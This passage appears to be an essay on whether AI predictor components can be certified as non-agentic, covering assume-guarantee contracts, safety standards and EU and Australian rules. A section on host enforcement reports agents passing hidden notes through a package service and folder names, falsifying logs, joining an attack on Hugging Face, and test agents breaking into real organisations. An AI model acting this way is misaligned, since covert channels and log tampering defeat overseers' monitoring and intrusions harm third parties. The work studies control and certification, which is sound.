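A score could be useful without being additive if there were another rule for combining it. Control engineers have such a rule for *gain*, the most a part can amplify a signal. If the gains of two parts in a loop are 0.5 and 1.5, a signal shrinks to at most 0.75 of its size each time it goes round. The passes add up to at most 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ..., or 4 times the original signal, so the loop is stable. Khong and van der Schaft prove, for one class of systems, that a part is stable with every surrounding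 system of gain up to α only if its own gain is below 1/α. The supplier needs to know only one number about the customer's system, the upper limit on its gain. No comparable rule is known for goal-directedness, and the mouse examples show that such a rule would need more information than the scores.

**Closeness to a reference component.** An approach based on cryptography could avoid defining agency. The replacement test described earlier compares P with a plain device that does the same job. Canetti's definition of security makes the same kind of comparison, but covers every permitted surrounding system.

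To apply the idea to AI, let Q be a reference component that everybody accepts as adding no goal. Suppose that P and Q both answer by drawing at random from a list of possible answers. Suppose also that, for every possible input, the probability that P gives any particular answer or group of answers is within *ε* of Q's. (Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance.) Then if a surrounding system calls P at most *n* times,

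|Pr(event with P) − Pr(event with Q)| ≤ *nε*

for every event in the surrounding system.

To see why, imagine two copies of the system, one containing P and the other containing Q. We can pair their random draws so that the answers to the same input differ with probability at most *ε*. As long as all the answers so far have matched, both copies are in the same state and ask the same next question. The chance that any of *n* answers differs is therefore at most *nε*. (This assumes that each input contains everything the answer depends on, including any relevant history.)

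If *ε* is one in a million and the system makes 10,000 calls, replacing Q with P changes the probability of any event by at most 1 percentage point. This includes resisting shutdown, steering a mouse to the left, or any other behaviour that somebody might consider agentic, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how one defines agency. It also holds when the surroundings are themselves agents. Of the candidates here, only this one holds for every system that stays within the limit on the number of calls.

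However, this condition is very hard to satisfy. At a million calls, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, and a busy language model may produce a million words in a few minutes. The limit on *ε* must also hold for every input, not just on average. If P behaves badly only when it reads one particular phrase, a million random tests may never include that phrase, but a wrapper could include it in every call. Cryptographers solve this problem by proving that any program that can distinguish the protocol from the trusted party could also solve a mathematical problem they believe is too hard, but no similar proof is available for a large trained network.

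Forecasts raise a further difficulty because they are usually exact numbers. If P outputs 0.701 where Q outputs 0.700, the answers are different and *ε* is 1. Rounding both to 0.7 helps here, but not when the two numbers fall on either side of a rounding boundary. A small difference can also lead a wrapper that acts on whichever number is higher to choose a completely different action.

Somebody also has to specify Q. This is easy for a multiplication table, and for Schuurmans's 29 prompts a list of the correct outputs was enough. For a general predictor, Q might be the Bayesian posterior that Scientist AI aims at, but nobody can compute that posterior to compare it with P. A supplier could make the comparison more manageable by allowing only a short list of inputs and a fixed number of calls, but only if customers keep to those limits.

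## Certificates that limit how a component may be used

If a certificate depends on customers keeping to limits, someone has to write down the limits and someone has to check that customers follow them. Engineers who build cars and aircraft with parts from suppliers have a standard form for this, the *assume-guarantee contract*. The supplier states what it assumes about the component's surroundings and what the component will do as long as those assumptions hold.

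Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues define a contract in *Contracts for System Design* (2018) as a set of correct components and a set of legal surroundings (K in the earlier notation). They write that projects often go wrong between companies because nobody fully described the conditions of use, and that contracts help by exposing hidden assumptions and making somebody responsible for each one.

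### How a contract works

An earlier set of slides, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, gives the definition in symbols. We describe each part by the set of histories it allows, where a history is a complete record of inputs and outputs. When we connect two parts, only the histories that both allow can happen. Let *A* be the histories that satisfy the assumption and *G* those that satisfy the guarantee. Then

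- surroundings *E* are legal if *E* ⊆ *A*, and
- a component *M* is correct if *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*.

Suppose the supplier of the mouse-guiding predictor guarantees that every report is within 0.03 of the true chance, on the assumption that the description of the ice and the cheese is up to date. (This example is not from the slides.) If a customer feeds it yesterday's description and it reports 0.70 for a move whose true chance is 0.30, the supplier has not broken the guarantee, because the customer broke the assumption.

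Now suppose another firm sells a camera that keeps the description up to date as long as the lights are on. A customer who buys both products only has to keep the lights on, because the camera's guarantee takes care of the predictor's assumption. In general, the assumption left over for the customer is the largest set *A* that satisfies

*A* ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *A* ∩ *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂.

Under the theory, a new version can also replace an old one if it makes no additional assumptions and keeps all the old guarantees. If a supplier adds a condition of use, the old certificate doesn't carry over to the new version, even if that version is better in every other way.

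One problem for a certifier of non-agency is that these contracts let a correct component do anything once the assumption fails. A predictor that gave honest reports when its descriptions were fresh and deceptive ones when they were stale would satisfy the contract above. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asks what a component can still guarantee when its neighbour breaks an assumption, and calls this "the hard one" in slides on *Modular Certification*.

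The other is that *G* is a list of acceptable histories, so one bad history is enough to show a breach. But agency in the causal sense depends on what the component would have done if its outputs had had different effects, and no single history contains that information. A contract can still include "is not an agent" under the more general definition, which allows any set of components, but the simple formulas for *A* and *G* then no longer apply. Benveniste and colleagues note that a test can prove that a component breaks its contract but not that it meets it, and this holds for both kinds of contract.

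### Parts for an unknown car

Chip makers often design parts without knowing which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, published by the chip supplier Microchip, defines "assumptions of use" as conditions that the company assembling the system must verify and fulfil. The supplier passes these on in a safety manual. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, the manual also describes what the buyer must do to integrate the part.

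The arrangement has limits even for cars. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard with worked examples of such elements, contains guidance, not requirements. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in applying the idea when car makers, their direct suppliers and chip makers share the safety work.

A bigger problem for AI is that the standard covers hazards from malfunctions but not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A predictor that gives accurate forecasts to a wrapper planning a cyberattack is not malfunctioning. AI suppliers could adopt the safety manual, but they would need a different list of hazards.

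The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows what can happen when an assumption is hard to find. Its navigation software reused a module from Ariane 4 that relied on a certain number fitting into 16 bits. On Ariane 5's flight path, the number was too large. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, blame the reuse of a module without a precise specification. Someone had recorded the 16-bit limit in an obscure part of a document, but it appeared nowhere in the code.

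*Critique of "Put it in the contract"* disputes that a contract in the code would have saved the rocket, partly because the main contractor's engineers would probably not have read a supplier's code. Both sides have a point. A written assumption can protect a system, but only if it reaches someone who knows how the new system will behave, and for an AI component that person works for the customer.

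### Safety as a property of the whole

Some safety engineers object to this whole approach. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that safety is "a system property, not a component property", and that engineers must control it at the system level. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, which was normal. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software switched off the descent engines. The craft crashed, although the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

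DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, likewise concludes in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that studying components outside their system cannot establish safety.

A contract might have caught the lander's problem if somebody had thought to list spurious signals in the contract for the legs. That entry would have contradicted the software's assumption that a signal meant landing. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes a harder case. Engineers verify that parts A and B together have one property, and that A and C together have another. When they connect all three, C disturbs the interaction between A and B in a way nobody considered, and the first property fails. Rushby gives this as the reason why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

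In *Beyond Integration*, Rushby agrees that the properties we care about belong to systems, but he still defends assessing components. Aircraft makers now buy so many subsystems from suppliers that they understand them less well than they used to, so he thinks that examining only the whole is no longer credible. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, adds that traditional certification relies on a fixed, complete system, while newer aircraft electronics are meant to allow configuration changes in service. AI products change far more often, since a customer can add a tool in minutes.

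Contracts are consistent with Leveson's point if the builder remains responsible for showing that the whole system is safe. The supplier shows that the component meets its guarantee under the contract's assumptions. The builder then shows that those assumptions hold and that the guarantees are enough to make the system safe. No supplier can do the builder's part, because it requires knowing what else is in the system and whom the system could hurt.

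Regulators were slow to accept even this division of labour. Rushby proposed it for aircraft software in *Modular Certification* (2001) because there was no established basis for certifying such components separately. In later slides, *Compositional Certification*, he reported that he knew of no stringent certification regime that had endorsed the approach.

### A specimen contract

The contract below is a hypothetical example. It covers a predictor with frozen weights that takes a description of the world and a possible action, and returns the probability that the action will succeed. The supplier guarantees, within a stated frame, that the predictor adds no goal of its own, meaning that its answers depend on the evidence and never on which outcome they would help bring about. The customer must meet five conditions, several of which resemble those that Scientist AI requires.

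| Condition | Promise it supports | Who can check it | What a breach looks like | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory across queries | That the component is not itself an agent, since it cannot learn from earlier answers | The host, for the predictor's own state; only the customer, for what the questions contain | A wrapper pastes yesterday's answers into today's question | Harm from a single answer |
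| No training on the effects of its outputs | That it adds no goal of its own | Whoever holds the weights and the training records | A customer fine-tunes it on clients' reactions | Goals it acquired before the sale |
| No selection by deployed results | That it adds no goal of its own | The supplier, for its own releases; nobody, for the whole market | A team keeps whichever version brought in the most sales | Selection by customers who change supplier |
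| A declared and readable wrapper | That it adds no goal of its own, since an auditor can look for the source of each goal | An auditor who has the code that is actually running | The wrapper lets a second language model choose the target | A harmful goal that anyone can read, and people who act on the answers |
| At most 1,000 chained queries per task | That it adds no goal of its own, since small biases have less chance to add up | The host, by counting | A customer splits one task among several accounts | Short plans, and harm that builds up over many tasks |

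A system containing the predictor can still be an agent under these conditions. The one-line wrapper that steers the mouse can satisfy all five, and the system still seeks cheese. The wrapper's code is readable, it queries the predictor twice per move, and it needs no memory of earlier answers if a camera supplies the description.

The memory condition is the hardest to state precisely. A user's follow-up question usually contains something from the previous answer, so a strict ban would rule out ordinary conversation. A looser ban would let a person, but not a program, carry information forward. The host couldn't enforce that distinction reliably, because the same words could come from either.

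A wrapper can still build long plans within the query limit. If there are 20 options at each step, 1,000 queries are enough to check all 400 two-step plans but not all 8,000 three-step plans. But a wrapper that picks the best option at each step before moving to the next needs only 20 queries per step, so it can build a ten-step plan with 200 queries. This plan may not be the best available, but it may be good enough to do harm.

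The limit is more useful for containing small departures from a trusted reference predictor, because the bound described earlier grows with the number of calls. If the departure is one in a million per query, the bound stays within 0.1 percentage points for a single task, but it guarantees nothing about a day in which a company runs 10,000 such tasks. The contract therefore has to define what counts as one task, and the customer will usually apply that definition.

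### What a host can enforce

A supplier that runs the predictor on its own computers can freeze the version, count queries, keep logs and refuse service. This fits Rushby's advice to monitor assumptions while a system is running and to treat a component as failed when it violates one. The supplier could also require customers to register their wrapper code, but it still would not see what they did with the answers.

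Recent incidents suggest that even a host that controls both the model and its surroundings can struggle to enforce a ban on shared memory. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. By May 2026, agents had discovered they could leave notes for one another in a service that installs software packages. In early July the service stopped working and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, but the agents started again by writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents passed over 70,000 messages and files to one another, and around 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

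OpenAI staff had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in May but had not recognised its importance. The package service was not meant to serve as a memory, so a contract that listed only the official memory would have left it out. Rushby's slides on modular certification include this kind of hazard, in which one part affects another through a channel outside their defined interface.

Logs were not fully reliable either. The agents had worked out how to make a log show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of those examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio suggest sending copies of an agent's actions to monitors through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't write to the record or detect that anyone is reading it.

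A host can also violate an assumption of use by mistake, while everybody believes it holds. In outside tests of Anthropic's models, the agents were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The agents broke into the systems of three real organisations.

These incidents involved agents with tools. A predictor that returned only a probability could not have left notes in a folder, but its wrapper could have, which is a reason to require the wrapper to be readable. The incidents also show that a contract needs a check on the component's actual surroundings, not just a signed statement about them.

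### What nobody can recall

Once a supplier releases a model's weights for download, the supplier can no longer count queries or refuse service. Anyone with a copy can add memory, retrain the model on sales figures or run it inside undisclosed software. A licence may forbid these uses, but the supplier would have to discover the breach and sue, and neither step would retrieve the copies.

Some assurance can remain after the weights are released. The supplier can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights so that buyers can confirm their copy matches the one the certifier examined. Facts about how the supplier trained the weights also remain true. But the supplier can no longer enforce the five conditions of use, so a certificate that depends on them protects only the customers who choose to comply.

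People can also break the conditions without trying to. Suppose a charity's staff ask a predictor which appeal letters will raise the most money, and they keep a shared list of the question wordings they used before good fundraising months. After a year, the list contains mostly wordings that seemed to get results. The staff have been selecting the predictor's inputs by their consequences, even though no engineer retrained it or wrote a selection rule.

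Markets do this on a larger scale. Suppose two predictors start with equal numbers of customers. Each year, 90% of the first one's customers renew but only 80% of the second's, because better results tend to follow the first one's forecasts. If nobody new joins, the first will have about 76% of the remaining customers after ten renewals. Its supplier may have kept to the contract by ignoring sales when choosing which version to release, but the more persuasive product can still spread.

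### What current rules require

The EU AI Act already divides duties between suppliers of general-purpose models and builders of systems that use them. Article 53 requires suppliers to give builders enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The required information, listed in an annex, is close to a safety manual. It includes the kinds of system the model can go into, the acceptable-use policy and how the model can interact with outside hardware and software. The Act exempts many free and open-source models from this duty, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

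The Act puts most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on the company that provides the finished system. Once those rules apply, Article 25 will require that company to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. This exception treats a stated limit on use much as a contract does, but whoever ignores the limit may get less help making the system safe.

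The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for suppliers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models. It includes a standard documentation form. Under the code, suppliers of models with systemic risk should also assess the risk of losing control of the model, and test it with wrappers and tools like those they expect customers to use. They might well look for signs that the model pursues goals of its own, but they would produce a risk assessment, not a certificate that the model is non-agentic.

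The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI, written for its own agencies, leaves more of the checking to whoever uses the system. It requires agencies to test agents against unexpected inputs and to evaluate how they interact with their tools, environment and memory. It also calls for periodic re-validation. These requirements fit Leveson's view that the whole system needs checking. But the memory tests cover how accurately and quickly an agent stores and retrieves information, not whether memory lets it pursue a goal that it could not pursue before.

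Neither the EU's rules nor Australia's guidance certifies components as non-agentic, and the two define "agent" differently. The European Commission counts an AI agent as a system, while the Australian Government defines it as a component. The Australian Government reserves "agentic AI" for the larger arrangement, in which an orchestration layer coordinates agents and controls their use of tools. It adds that many AI agents only make predictions or recommendations. A predictor sold as "non-agentic" in the EU could therefore, unchanged, be part of what an Australian agency calls an agent.
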